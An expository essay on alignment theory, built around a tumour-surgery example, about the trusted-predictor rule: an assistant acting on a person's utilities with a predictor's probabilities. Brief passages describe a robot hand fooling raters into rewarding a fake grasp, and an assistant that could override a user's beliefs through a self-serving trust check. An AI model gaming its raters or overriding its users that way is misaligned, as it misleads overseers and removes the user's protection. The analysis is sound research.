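# Optimising a person's utility with the probabilities of a predictor they trust more

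## What the proposal says and where it comes from

Anyone who acts on another person's behalf, whether a doctor, a trustee or a piece of software, needs to know what that person values and how likely each outcome is. The person is the obvious authority on her own values, but she may be a poor judge of the likelihoods. The trusted-predictor rule is a proposal that an AI assistant should take the values from the person and the probabilities from another source, provided that she would trust that source more than her own judgement. This source, called the predictor, can be an algorithm, a human expert, a betting market or the assistant's own model of the world.

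Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stated the rule in one sentence, in a reply to a reader of his post *Policy Alignment* (2018). He offered it to defend a more general idea and left most of its details open. The condition about trust is the most important part of the rule, because without it the assistant would overrule people whenever its probabilities differed from theirs.

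### A patient with a choice

The standard rule in decision theory for choosing under uncertainty is to take the option with the highest expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number that represents how good the outcome is by the chooser's own standards. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Adding ten to every utility, or doubling them all, changes no choice, so a utility of 70 is meaningful only in relation to the other utilities.

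A patient has a tumour that may or may not be aggressive, and she can have an operation now or wait. She rates waiting at 100 if the tumour is not aggressive and 20 if it is. She rates the operation at 80 if the tumour is not aggressive and 70 if it is.

| | Tumour aggressive | Tumour not aggressive | Expected utility if the chance is 0.2 | Expected utility if the chance is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
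| Operate | 70 | 80 | 78 | 74 |
| Wait | 20 | 100 | 84 | 52 |

She puts the chance of an aggressive tumour at 0.2. The expected utility of operating is then 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 80 = 78, and that of waiting is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 100 = 84, so she would wait. A predictor, perhaps a model trained on many scans, gives a probability of 0.6. With that probability, the expected utility is 74 for operating and 52 for waiting, so operating is better.

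The two options tie where 70p + 80(1 − p) = 20p + 100(1 − p), which gives p = 2/7, or about 0.286. Her figure is below that value and the predictor's is above it, so the choice depends on whose figure the assistant uses. If the predictor had given 0.25, waiting would have been better on either figure. All four utilities are hers, so she and the predictor disagree only about the probability of a tumour.

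### Three rules for the assistant

Write U_H for the patient's utilities, P_H for her probabilities, P_AI for the assistant's own probabilities and P_B for the predictor's. Let a stand for an option and s for the state of the tumour. The candidate rules differ only in whose probabilities go into the sum:

- Policy alignment: choose the a with the highest Σ P_H(s) × U_H(a, s).
- Value learning: choose the a with the highest Σ P_AI(s) × U_H(a, s).
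- Trusted predictor: choose the a with the highest Σ P_B(s) × U_H(a, s), provided the person would prefer this to the use of P_H.

Value learning is the usual starting point in research on AI alignment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists several methods that model human preferences as a reward or utility function for a machine to optimise. They include inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from her behaviour, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its output. This approach does not specify a role for the person's beliefs, so once the machine has her utilities, it applies its own probabilities to them by default.

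Suppose the assistant's own model also gives 0.6. Under value learning, the patient gets the operation however much or little she trusts the assistant. Under policy alignment, which uses only her 0.2, she waits. Under the trusted-predictor rule, she gets the operation if she would rather have the predictor's figure used than her own, and waits otherwise. So when she trusts the predictor, that rule and value learning both recommend operating and are easy to confuse. They differ when the assistant's own model is bad. If its 0.6 came from a corrupted scan, a value learner would still act on it, because the value-learning formula doesn't depend on her opinion of the assistant.

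### The post and its formula

Demski wrote *Policy Alignment* after a conversation with Stuart Armstrong, who had been working on how hard it is to infer human values. Demski had claimed that an agent which learns your utility function and tries to optimise it is still not perfectly aligned with you, even if we pretend that "your utility function" is well defined. Armstrong challenged him to write up specific examples. The post gives several counterexamples to value learning and sketches an alternative that came out of a separate conversation with Andrew Critch. Demski first called this alternative "policy approval", and Wei Dai suggested the present name in the comments.

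Leaving aside irrationality, Demski argued, what someone wants from a helper is that the helper do the things she prefers it to do. He then imagined a perfectly rational person and a robot that has some body of evidence e. The robot's action in that situation, R(e), should be the a that maximises

Σ P_H(s | R(e) = a) × U_H(s)

Here s is a complete description of the world, including the action and its consequences. The first factor is the probability she gives to s, supposing that the robot does a when it has evidence e. The patient's sum is the simple case in which the robot has no evidence beyond hers.

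The formula appealed to Demski partly because it needs only the combination of probabilities and utilities, so the robot doesn't have to separate the two, which it couldn't do from behaviour alone. The robot has no direct access to P_H and U_H, so it still needs beliefs of its own, but it uses them only to estimate those two. An assistant that was sure of 0.6 and also knew that the patient would strongly object to an operation would therefore not operate. According to Demski, the scheme goes wrong only where the robot has a bad estimate of what the human believes or wants.

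Demski himself raised the objection that human beliefs are a poor foundation, and called it "somewhat true and somewhat not". He thought people can learn almost anything eventually, so an assistant that works from a person's starting beliefs will mostly behave as if it had updated them on a great deal of information. If a person trusts a machine-learning algorithm more than her own judgement, the assistant can run it and use its output, which is an early form of the trusted-predictor rule. He also granted that real people's probabilities are probably incoherent, so the assistant has to work out which parts of P_H are real beliefs and which are mistakes.

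### An objection from jbash

A commenter, jbash, objected to the premise that a helper should do what its user would prefer it to do: "I mean, I REALLY don't want that or anything like that." Someone who did want that, jbash argued, could build a machine that follows orders. In jbash's view, the point of a smarter assistant is that it can reach outcomes its user can't foresee, by means its user can't think up. So jbash wanted the assistant to do whatever would leave jbash happiest with the state of the world afterwards. The commenter conceded that this wording gets awkward if the assistant's actions change its user's preferences, but didn't see that as a reason to fall back on "pre-existing guesses about desirable actions".

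Demski replied that the assistant can do many things its user would never have thought of. It might have more computing power to search for plans that score well by the user's own probabilities and utilities, and could then tell the user the answer. Or there might be an algorithm, which he called P′, whose beliefs the user trusts more than their own, or would come to trust more under certain conditions, provided the AI can find out for itself whether those conditions are met. The assistant can then maximise the user's utility under P′, "since you would prefer that".

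The clause about conditions widens the rule considerably. Our patient may never have heard of the model that read her scan, but she might still hold that she would defer to any model that doctors had tested on tumours like hers and that had a good record there. The assistant can look up that record, which she can't do herself. This makes the rule usable for nearly everyone, since few people know much about predictors. But it also leaves the assistant to decide whether it may set her beliefs aside, so a careless or self-serving check would remove the protection that the proviso gives her.

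Demski qualified the suggestion that the assistant find a plan and tell the user. Out of concern for the user's autonomy, he added that the assistant should do so only if the user likes to be told such answers. He did not repeat this condition for P′, though it seems at least as important there, because the assistant may act on figures that the user has never seen.

### Why the rule follows from policy alignment

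Demski had argued for using the person's own probabilities, and his reply seems to retreat from this by letting the assistant use someone else's. The words "since you would prefer that" are meant to reconcile the two positions, and the patient's case, with a few more numbers, shows how they do.

Say she hasn't yet heard from the predictor. She expects it to report either 0.6 or 0.1, and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it will report 0.6. She also trusts the predictor so strongly that she would adopt either report as her own probability of an aggressive tumour. These beliefs are consistent with her current probability of 0.2, because 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2.

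She can evaluate the assistant's policies using her own probabilities, P_H. Always waiting is worth 84, and always operating is worth 78. A third policy is to do whatever is best given the predictor's probability. If the predictor reports 0.6, the assistant operates, which is worth 74. If it reports 0.1, the assistant waits, which is worth 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 100 = 92. Weighted by her probabilities for the two reports, this policy is worth 0.2 × 74 + 0.8 × 92 = 88.4. That is more than either of the other policies, so by P_H she wants the assistant to use P_B.

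Demski's formula gives the same result when e is "the predictor reported 0.6". Choosing to operate rather than wait in response to that report makes a difference only in worlds where the report arrives, and in those worlds her own probability is 0.6. Her 0.2 and the predictor's 0.6 don't conflict, because 0.2 is her probability before the report and she would change it to 0.6 afterwards.

Change her opinion of the predictor and the formula changes its recommendation. If she took the reports for random noise, her probability after a report of 0.6 would still be 0.2. The policy of following the predictor would then be worth 0.2 × 78 + 0.8 × 84 = 82.8, less than the 84 she expects from waiting, and a policy-aligned assistant would ignore the predictor. The trusted-predictor rule is therefore what policy alignment amounts to for a person who trusts a predictor. (She need not adopt its figures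 outright. A weaker condition called total trust is enough, and there is a theorem to that effect.)

The same reasoning applies to a case raised by another commenter, in which an AI knows the winning lottery numbers but has no chance to explain how. The commenter suggested that the AI should surely buy the ticket, even though its user would object. Demski answered that this depends on whether the user trusts the AI's beliefs about lottery tickets. If she considers them calibrated, meaning that events the AI gives probability p happen about a fraction p of the time, she will like the policy of buying in such cases, and the AI will buy. If she considers them unreliable, she has no reason to want the purchase.

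The commenter's reply showed that part of the dispute was about what "aligned" should mean. The commenter held that an AI with the true utilities and the true probabilities is aligned, whether or not it can justify itself to anyone. Demski wanted people to have a good argument for trusting that the AI has their interests in mind. If an AI happened to have the right probabilities but couldn't show it, people might reasonably judge it overconfident and want to shut it down. The commenter conceded that the purely results-based notion doesn't seem practically realisable. This concession is important because nobody can compare an AI's probabilities with the true ones, so in practice people have only their grounds for trust to go on.

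Another challenge in the same thread as jbash's, a more technical one, was whether the assistant would pass on what it had found. If it grades its actions by the user's present beliefs, "tell her the right answer" looks excellent, but the particular sentence it has to say may look bad. To a patient at 0.2, "have the operation" is poor advice, worth 78 against 84. If "tell her the right answer" can count as a single action, it is hard to see why "do the right thing" shouldn't count as one too, and that would allow the unchecked optimisation that policy alignment was supposed to prevent. Demski said he would try to write up a proof that the assistant can do what he thought it could.

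For the patient, the e in his formula seems to be enough of an answer. She grades "advise an operation on a report of 0.6", which she understands. The problem arises when the evidence is an enormous stream of data, parts of which no human can follow. Demski had already raised this problem in the post. He suggested that the assistant optimise over compact descriptions of its policy, but admitted that it is unclear what it would take to describe a policy correctly in terms a human could understand. Elsewhere in the comments, he also admitted that people may easily be mistaken about which algorithms to trust, which applies directly to the trusted-predictor rule.

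### Whose prior?

Besides suggesting a new name, Wei Dai wrote that he was so unsure what his own probabilities ought to be that he doubted they contained anything an AI should learn and use uncritically. If probabilities measure something objective, such as how real each possible world is, he would want the AI to use its greater intellect to find the correct ones. If they measure how much he cares about each world, then maybe it should learn his. Demski partly agreed. He accepted policy alignment only as far as he accepted updateless decision theory, which he did not accept entirely. In that theory, an agent chooses all its actions using one fixed prior (its probabilities before any evidence comes in). He suspected that there was "something non-obvious to be said" about how far a person's probabilities lead them to trust other sets of beliefs.

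Demski came back to the question in November 2020, in a comment on John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020). Wentworth had pointed out that people value things they never observe directly, such as a stranger's happiness, and that these things have a place in a person's model of the world but may not have one in an AI's. Demski argued against responding by keeping the person's utility function and replacing her model with the AI's better one, because a perfectly rational person has no reason to want that replacement for its own sake. If an AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and the person doesn't trust that belief, the AI can make plans that she doesn't trust, even if it has her utility function exactly right. If she does trust the AI's model, an AI that starts from her prior will trust it too, so "nothing is lost" by giving the AI her prior along with her utilities. He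 concluded that learning a person's prior is as much a part of alignment as learning her values.

Demski quoted jbash's protest as an example of the resistance he had met. He agreed that people's actual beliefs are badly broken, so by "prior" he meant the one that people endorse on reflection, not one that an AI could extract from behaviour or a brain scan.

This is a better answer to jbash than the one from 2018, but it has a drawback. Suppose the patient's 0.2 rests on a neighbour's story about a harmless lump, and she would reject it after a minute's thought. The prior she would endorse might then be above 2/7 even without a predictor, and the assistant would operate on the basis of beliefs she doesn't currently hold. How much authority that gives the assistant depends on how it works out what she would endorse, and the comment offers no procedure for this. Demski's follow-up post of January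 2021 stays closer to what people already believe. It proposes that AIs pursue our values using whichever models people themselves believe to "track the things we care about well". For instance, a person can believe that an outstanding psychiatrist judges fine degrees of depression more accurately than she does, and so want the psychiatrist's estimate used.

### How an assistant with your prior can beat you

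Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical approach to alignment that she calls the learning-theoretic agenda, agreed with Demski in her own review of Wentworth's post that the AI should use the user's prior as well as the user's utility function. Her reason was that running the AI ought to be rational from the user's point of view. But she saw a puzzle. To infer the user's prior and utility function from the user's behaviour, the AI has to assume that the user acts nearly optimally given that prior. If that is so, and the AI works from the same prior towards the same goals, it is unclear how the AI can do better than the user.

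Kosoy's answer is that the AI observes and acts through different channels from the user's. Two agents can start from the same prior and end up with different beliefs because they see different things. She granted that this might seem unsatisfactory at first, since we expect an AI to be smarter than its user and not just better equipped. She responds by treating a programmable computer as more equipment. The AI can run programs and observe their output, which in effect gives it a richer set of hypotheses than the user has, so being smarter becomes a special case of having better channels. She developed the idea within a formal model that she said left many questions open. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), her later overview of the programme, describes a hypothesised protocol for learning a user's values and acting on them.

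The patient's assistant fits this account. It shares her prior and her utilities, and its only advantage is that it can run the predictor and read the result. She expects that access to raise her prospects from 84 to 88.4, but only because her prior already includes a view of how informative a report of 0.6 is. A user who believed every predictor's output was noise would expect no benefit from the same access.

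## Working out what a person wants when their beliefs are wrong

The trusted-predictor rule uses the patient's utilities but not her probabilities, so the assistant must tell them apart. This is easy if she states both sincerely. But few people can write out their utilities, and most methods for learning people's values start from their behaviour. Choices alone can't separate utilities from probabilities, however many the assistant observes.

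### Two readings of the same patient

The patient in the running example thinks an aggressive tumour is unlikely, and she has a great deal at stake if she has one. This is the hopeful reading of her behaviour. On the stoical reading, she thinks an aggressive tumour is more likely than not, but she has less at stake in that case and more at stake if the tumour is not aggressive.

| | Hopeful reading | Stoical reading |
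|---|---|---|
| Her probability of an aggressive tumour | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Utilities if aggressive (operate, wait) | 70, 20 | 23.3, 6.7 |
| Utilities if not aggressive (operate, wait) | 80, 100 | 160, 200 |
| Expected utilities on her own probability (operate, wait) | 78, 84 | 78, 84 |
| Expected utilities on the predictor's 0.6 (operate, wait) | 74, 52 | 78, 84 |

Both readings fit a patient who waits. We can turn the hopeful one into the stoical one by multiplying her utilities in each state by the old probability of that state divided by the new one. The factor is 0.2/0.6, or one third, if the tumour is aggressive, and 0.8/0.4, or two, if it is not. Each product of a probability and a utility stays the same, so the expected utilities do too. Adding more options, such as a drug or a second scan, doesn't help distinguish the readings, because the same multiplication also preserves the expected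 utilities of those options. This works for any probability strictly between 0 and 1, so her choices are compatible with every such belief.

The two readings lead to different choices when the assistant uses the predictor's probability of 0.6. On the hopeful reading, the score of waiting falls to 52, so the assistant operates. On the stoical reading, she already believed the probability was 0.6, so the assistant still waits. It would operate only if the predictor reported more than 12/17, about 0.71.

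The value of an outcome to someone may depend on the state of the world in which she gets it. Because of this state-dependence, we can't work out her probabilities just by offering her bets. Suppose she will pay at most a fifth of a cash prize for a ticket that wins the prize if the tumour is aggressive. She may think the ticket has a one-in-five chance of winning, or she may think its chances are better but expect to have less use for money when she is seriously ill.

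A standard value learner would arrive at the stoical reading, even though it may look contrived. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) point out in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* that most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the person knows how the world works. If the true chance is 0.6, such an algorithm assumes that she believes it is 0.6, so it has to explain her waiting by her utilities, and her mistake about the tumour is counted as part of what she wants.

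Policy alignment avoids this problem because Demski's formula uses only the products and treats the predictor's report as evidence, instead of copying its figure into the sum. In the earlier example, the patient thinks the predictor has a 0.6 chance of reporting 0.6 if the tumour is aggressive and a 0.1 chance if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the report raises a hopeful patient's probability of an aggressive tumour from 0.2 to 0.6 and a stoical patient's from 0.6 to 0.9. Operating then beats waiting by 74 to 52 on the hopeful reading and by 37 to 26 on the stoical one, so the assistant operates either way. The problem comes from substituting the predictor's figure for hers, which is correct only on the reading where she takes that figure at face value, and the assistant can't tell from her behaviour which reading that is.

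### The Jeffrey-Bolker result

Demski relied on a related result that goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In their theory, probabilities and utilities both belong to propositions, including propositions about what the agent does. The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Fix the scale so that a proposition certain to be true has utility zero. Now choose a number c and make two replacements for every proposition X:

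P(X) becomes P(X) × (1 + c × V(X))

V(X) becomes V(X) / (1 + c × V(X))

As long as 1 + c × V(X), where V is the utility, is positive for every proposition X, the new probabilities add up to one and the new utilities rank all propositions in the same order as the old ones.

For instance, a patient waiting for test results might give bad news a probability of 0.2 and a utility of −40, and good news a probability of 0.8 and a utility of +10. With c = 0.01, bad news gets a probability of 0.12 and a utility of about −66.7, and good news gets 0.88 and about 9.1. She now thinks bad news is less likely and minds it more, but her preferences haven't changed. Demski calls this change a Jeffrey-Bolker rotation. His example is an agent that cares only about love and seems to ignore evidence that love isn't real. We can say either that the agent gives that possibility a tiny probability or that it doesn't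 care what happens in a world without love.

Rotation allows less freedom to reweight probabilities than state-dependence does. In a rotation, a single number c controls the reweighting, which depends only on how good a proposition is. The stoical reading, by contrast, came from choosing a separate factor for each state of the tumour. Rotation is also impossible if utilities have neither an upper nor a lower bound, because then every c except zero makes some probability negative. State-dependence is the more serious problem for an assistant that plans to replace somebody's probabilities.

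### When the person may also reason badly

So far the patient has maximised expected utility perfectly. If the assistant must allow for mistakes in her reasoning as well as in her beliefs, it becomes harder to work out what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality, biases and errors. They assume an observer who knows exactly how the person would act in every situation.

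Even for this observer, every possible reward function fits the behaviour if it is paired with the right planner. This is because one possible planner produces exactly this behaviour whatever reward function it receives.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out such planners. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. The simplest explanations include one in which a person wants nothing and acts by rote, and one in which all she wants in each situation is to do whatever she does there. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length with all the values reversed. Under the reversed explanation, the patient hates what she appears to want and reliably picks the option she likes least.

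They acknowledge a weakness in the argument. Program length depends on the programming language, and one can design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. They therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, but nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. Still, it would be surprising if the choice of language provided the missing knowledge of what people value, and they conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" that observation can't supply. They add that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

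### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) was an early attempt to build such assumptions into a statistical model. It simulates a person who walks around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. She may have false beliefs about which places are open. She may also discount the future inconsistently, so that she sets out for a vegetarian café but gives in to a donut shop on the way. The program starts with a range of possible utilities, beliefs, discount rates and amounts of random error, and uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations best explain an observed walk.

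Different combinations of beliefs and preferences can explain the same behaviour. In one example, a person walks to a vegetarian café by a long route that passes a closed noodle shop. If she was confident that the noodle shop was open, the best explanation is that she likes noodles a lot. If she didn't think it was open, her route is no evidence of how much she likes noodles. The program keeps both possibilities, along with a third, that she took that route to avoid the donut shop. When two explanations predict the walk equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged from the starting assumptions.

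Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges:

- They told 120 people that the walker knew the facts, and showed them earlier walks that suggested a preference for the vegetarian café. These judges gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.
- They gave 71 others no such background and asked them to explain one of two walks in their own words. For each walk, the program and the judges agreed on the three leading explanations, and false beliefs and plain preferences did better than inconsistency over time.
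- They showed 50 people a walker who chose the donut shop twice and the café once. Of these, 54% inferred that the walker preferred the café, and the program gave that a probability of 0.59.

The margin of error on the 54% was seven points, so the last result doesn't establish that most people draw this inference. A larger limitation is that the walkers were fictional and the program was tested by its agreement with human judges. Evans and colleagues called for alternatives to that standard. If the program is built on a mistaken assumption about people that the judges share, its answers can match theirs and still be wrong.

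### What breaks the tie

The simplest remedy is to ask the patient how likely she thinks an aggressive tumour is. If she says 0.2, the assistant can choose the hopeful reading. This assumes that she answers honestly and bases her choices on the figure she gives, but people can repeat a doctor's figure without acting on it. If she does that, the utilities the assistant infers from her answer will predict her next decisions badly. Rewording the question may also change her answer, and with it the inferred utilities, even though what she cares about has stayed the same.

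Her choice after being told the odds is also evidence of what she wants, provided the odds are somewhere in the middle. On either reading, she would have the operation if she knew the tumour was aggressive and wait if she knew it was not. But suppose a doctor tells her the chance that it is aggressive is one half. Operating is then worth 75 and waiting 60 on the hopeful reading, so she would operate. On the stoical reading they are worth 91.7 and 103.3, so she would wait.

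This works only if she takes the doctor's figure at face value. A stoical patient who heard "one half" but privately concluded that the probability was 0.86 would also choose the operation. An assistant can check by asking what she would choose at several probabilities. If her choice hardly changes between 0.1 and 0.9, or if the probability at which it changes depends on which doctor gives the figure, she is probably not using the figures as given.

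Another approach is to assume something about her utilities, for example that a certain prize is worth the same to her whether or not the tumour is aggressive. Her bets for that prize then reveal her probability that it is aggressive. A donation to a charity she supports might qualify, but a walking holiday would not. If the holiday were worth half as much to her with an aggressive tumour, her bets would imply a probability of 1/9, or about 0.11, when her actual probability was 0.2. Comparing her bets for different prizes would expose that mistake, because they would imply different probabilities. If they implied the same probability, that would be weaker evidence that the assumption was right, since illness might reduce the value of all the prizes by the same factor.

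### Learning a player's mistaken physics

Reddy and colleagues separated people's beliefs from their goals by inferring the beliefs first. They watched people pursue goals the researchers already knew, inferred what those people believed, and used those beliefs to interpret behaviour whose goal was unknown. They then built a working assistant that keeps a person's goal but replaces her model of the world with a better one.

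Their method assumes that a person acts almost optimally given her beliefs about how her actions affect the world. It searches for the beliefs that would make her actions on the known tasks most likely. It needs several tasks because, with only one, a belief that every action leads straight to the goal would explain anything she does. That explanation fails only when she pursues different goals. Even with several tasks, more than one set of beliefs may fit equally well, so in some experiments the researchers also assumed that her beliefs were not too far from the truth.

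In one simulation, a user steered a point towards a target as if inertia didn't exist, and kept overshooting. The method inferred this false belief. In another, a user on a seven-by-seven grid mixed up the direction buttons. Standard inverse reinforcement learning couldn't work out what this user wanted until it was given the inferred beliefs. A rival method that tried to infer goals and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

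In the human study, 12 participants played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, and the researchers varied which came first. Unaided players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity, and their play best fit a version of the game's physics that ran slower than the real one. For each key press, the assistant used the slower physics to work out where the player expected the spacecraft to go, then took the action that would bring it closest to there in the real game.

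Players succeeded significantly more often with the assistant (F(1,11) = 109.58, p < 0.0001) and crashed significantly less often (F(1,11) = 126.33, p < 0.0001). Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

These effects are large for a small study, but the setting favoured the method. The assistant had the game's actual physics, so the reliability of its predictions was not in question. It needed to know only where the player wanted to be a moment later, not a full set of utilities. The players also seem to have shared a misconception. The assistant helped each player using data from earlier players, and a later check found that the player's own data led to the same model. A patient whose belief comes from a neighbour's story has no group of earlier patients with the same belief for an assistant to learn from.

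The method also may not have found beliefs at all. Reddy and colleagues note that people might know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the full one is too hard to compute. Slow reactions might produce similar behaviour. The distinction hardly matters for landing a spacecraft, but an assistant meant to replace a person's beliefs needs evidence that those beliefs caused the mistakes.

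### Ratings from people who misread what they see

Much of what AI systems learn about human values now comes from people who rate the systems' output. These evaluators can be wrong about what they are rating. In a well-known case, evaluators rewarded a simulated robot hand because they thought it had grasped a ball, when it was hovering between the ball and the camera. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating such a rating as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. A system that modelled the illusion would infer that the evaluator wanted the hand to grasp the ball, and would then reward real grasping.

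In their theory, an evaluator's rating is the sum of the values she places on certain features, each multiplied by how strongly she believes that feature is present. This has the same form as the patient's expected utility, with beliefs about features in place of probabilities. The learner divides out the beliefs to get the values, then applies those values to the features that are actually present.

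In one example, a child called Alice rates four stories. The first breaks rules and has a moral, and she gives it −3. The second has a non-linear plot and a moral, and gets 1. The third is scary and has a moral, and gets 0. The fourth has three units of non-linear plot and two of moral, and gets 4. Only one set of values fits these ratings: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear plots, 1 for scariness and −1 for morals. If the learner knew in advance that children who like scary stories dislike morals to the same degree, it could work out the same values without the third story. This expresses the assumption about utilities from the previous discussion as a formula.

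Lang and Forré worked out when an evaluator's ratings are enough to determine what she wants. They represent the features of each behaviour as a list of numbers. The ratings are enough if the true list for every possible behaviour is a weighted sum of the lists that the evaluator believed she was looking at. If nothing is known about her values in advance, this condition is also necessary. This means she has to have noticed every feature that matters, in enough different combinations.

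They use computer code to illustrate a failure. An evaluator rates four pieces of code, one of which contains a security hole that she misses. None of her ratings depends on what she thinks of security holes, so a learner can't rule out that she likes them. If the learner knows what she believed about each piece, adding a fifth with a hole that she notices solves the problem, even though she is still wrong about the earlier one.

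Extending the example shows what happens when the learner is wrong about what she believes. Say she values working code at 2 and a security hole at −5. She gives a 2 to the piece with the missed hole, so a learner that assumes she saw the hole will conclude that she doesn't mind holes. But she spots the hole in the fifth piece and gives that piece −3. The learner now has ratings of 2 and −3 for two pieces of code with identical features, which is a clear sign that its account of her beliefs is false. Without the fifth piece, it would have no evidence of the mistake.

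No one has a complete list of what an evaluator cares about, let alone what she believes about each item. Lang and Forré therefore let the learner use a broader model than the true one, as long as it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows. A broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity, but if the ratings remove all of it, the learner finds the right values without knowing the true model. They propose building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but the work is entirely theoretical. It assumes that values add up and, in the main analysis, that an evaluator can put an exact number on each thing she sees.

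### Beliefs hidden inside preferences

Sometimes a rating is distorted by a person's belief about how capable the AI system is, rather than by a belief about what happened. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) studied these beliefs about capability in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Driving fast along a cliff edge is a good choice for an excellent driver but a terrible one for a clumsy driver, so a person comparing two drives may be judging the driver as well as the route.

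To test this, they recruited 259 people to compare 15 pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car. In each pair, one clip showed a faster drive and the other a more cautious one, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. After attention checks and some balancing of group sizes, 46 people remained in each group. Those who had seen the crashes favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31, and the group without a video didn't differ significantly from either other group. The analysis kept only answers given with extremely high confidence, so the result may not apply to ordinary, less certain judgements.

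Dandekar and colleagues also simulated the consequences on a grid with a goal worth 200 and cliffs worth −200. They varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the simulated evaluator thought it did. When the agent never moved at random, the average return was 7.92 with an evaluator who knew this and 1.71 with one who thought 30% of its moves were random. When half its moves were random, the average return was −7.36 with an evaluator who knew this and −8.45 with one who thought none were. But when 10% of its moves were random, the average return was lower with an evaluator who knew this (1.47) than with one who thought none were (3.11).

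The same thing can happen to the patient's utilities. She rates an operation on an aggressive tumour at 70. Perhaps she would rate it at 90 if it went smoothly and 50 if it left her in lasting pain, and she believes that half of such operations cause lasting pain. Her 70 is then an expected utility that depends on that belief. If only one operation in ten causes lasting pain, the figure should be 86. An assistant that replaced her probability for the tumour but kept the 70 would still be acting on her mistaken belief about surgery. It is hard to say how finely the assistant must describe the outcomes before it can treat her ratings as pure values, and a longer list of outcomes means more questions for her to answer.

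### How much a wrong assumption matters

In the running example, the assistant can misjudge her belief of 0.2 somewhat, work out her utilities from the wrong figure, and still make the right decision. With the predictor at 0.6, it operates unless it puts her belief above about 0.48. If the predictor reported 0.3, putting her belief at 0.22 would be enough to change the decision, but the correct scores there are 77 for operating and 76 for waiting, so the wrong choice would lower her score by only 1.

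Wrong assumptions do more harm when preferences are inferred from longer sequences of decisions. In two papers, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate analysed what happens when a learner's assumptions about how people turn preferences into behaviour are slightly false. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) worked out how far behaviour may depart from each of the standard assumptions before the inferences become faulty, but it could only classify two sets of preferences as equivalent or not. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measured the size of the error, using a distance that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all courses of action in the same way. It concluded that very mild errors in the assumptions can lead to very large errors in the inferred preferences.

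That statement is about guarantees, because under their definition a method is robust only if the error stays small for every reward function under consideration. A method can fail this test and still do well for most people, but an assistant can't easily tell whether the person it serves is one of the exceptions.

Their framework also shows that knowing the person's beliefs exactly may not be enough to work out what she wants. Under two of the standard assumptions about behaviour, her actions don't distinguish between reward functions that have the same average under the probabilities she acts on. At 0.2, waiting is worth 84 to the patient whether its utilities are 20 and 100 or both 84, and operating is worth 78 whether its utilities are 70 and 80 or both 78. Either way, she chooses to wait as long as she believes 0.2. At the predictor's 0.6, however, the original utilities favour operating,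 while the flat ones still favour waiting. An assistant that has seen her choose only at 0.2 therefore has to ask about each outcome separately, or find choices she made when she held different beliefs.

Skalse and Abate also point to earlier work on particular false assumptions. Viano and colleagues (2021) studied learners that are wrong about how actions affect the world, and proposed an algorithm to reduce the damage. Freedman and colleagues (2020) studied learners that are wrong about which options a person had, and found that this can be catastrophic. For example, if nobody told the patient about a third treatment but the assistant thinks she knew about it, the assistant will interpret her silence as a refusal.

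A person's beliefs can also change while the assistant is observing them. Reddy and colleagues assumed that a player's beliefs about the physics stay fixed, which is reasonable for someone with a little practice but not for someone who is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who acts badly at first and improves. It considers a learner whose average shortfall shrinks towards zero and one whose behaviour becomes optimal apart from random noise. It proves guarantees for some methods of inferring preferences and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. A patient may put the probability at 0.2 at her first appointment and at 0.4 by her third. If the assistant assumes that her belief stayed the same, it will attribute the resulting change in her decisions to her values.

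## When a person should prefer the predictor's probabilities

An assistant that has worked out the patient's utilities correctly must still meet the condition about trust. So far, trusting the predictor has meant that the patient would adopt any probability it reported. With some predictors, nobody can coherently have that much trust, but much less can justify the rule.

### Reflection and the modest expert

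Philosophers call this strong kind of trust reflection. A person reflects a predictor if, on learning its probabilities, she would make them her own:

P_H(s | the predictor's probabilities are Q) = Q(s)

This has to hold for every state s and every set of probabilities Q that she thinks the predictor might have. Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle of this kind for a person's own future opinions. In *Legitimate Deliberation*, an essay on what would justify trusting an AI, Demski calls van Fraassen's principle unrealistic for humans, because people forget things as well as learn them. For example, he wouldn't defer to his opinion a year from now about what he had for lunch yesterday.

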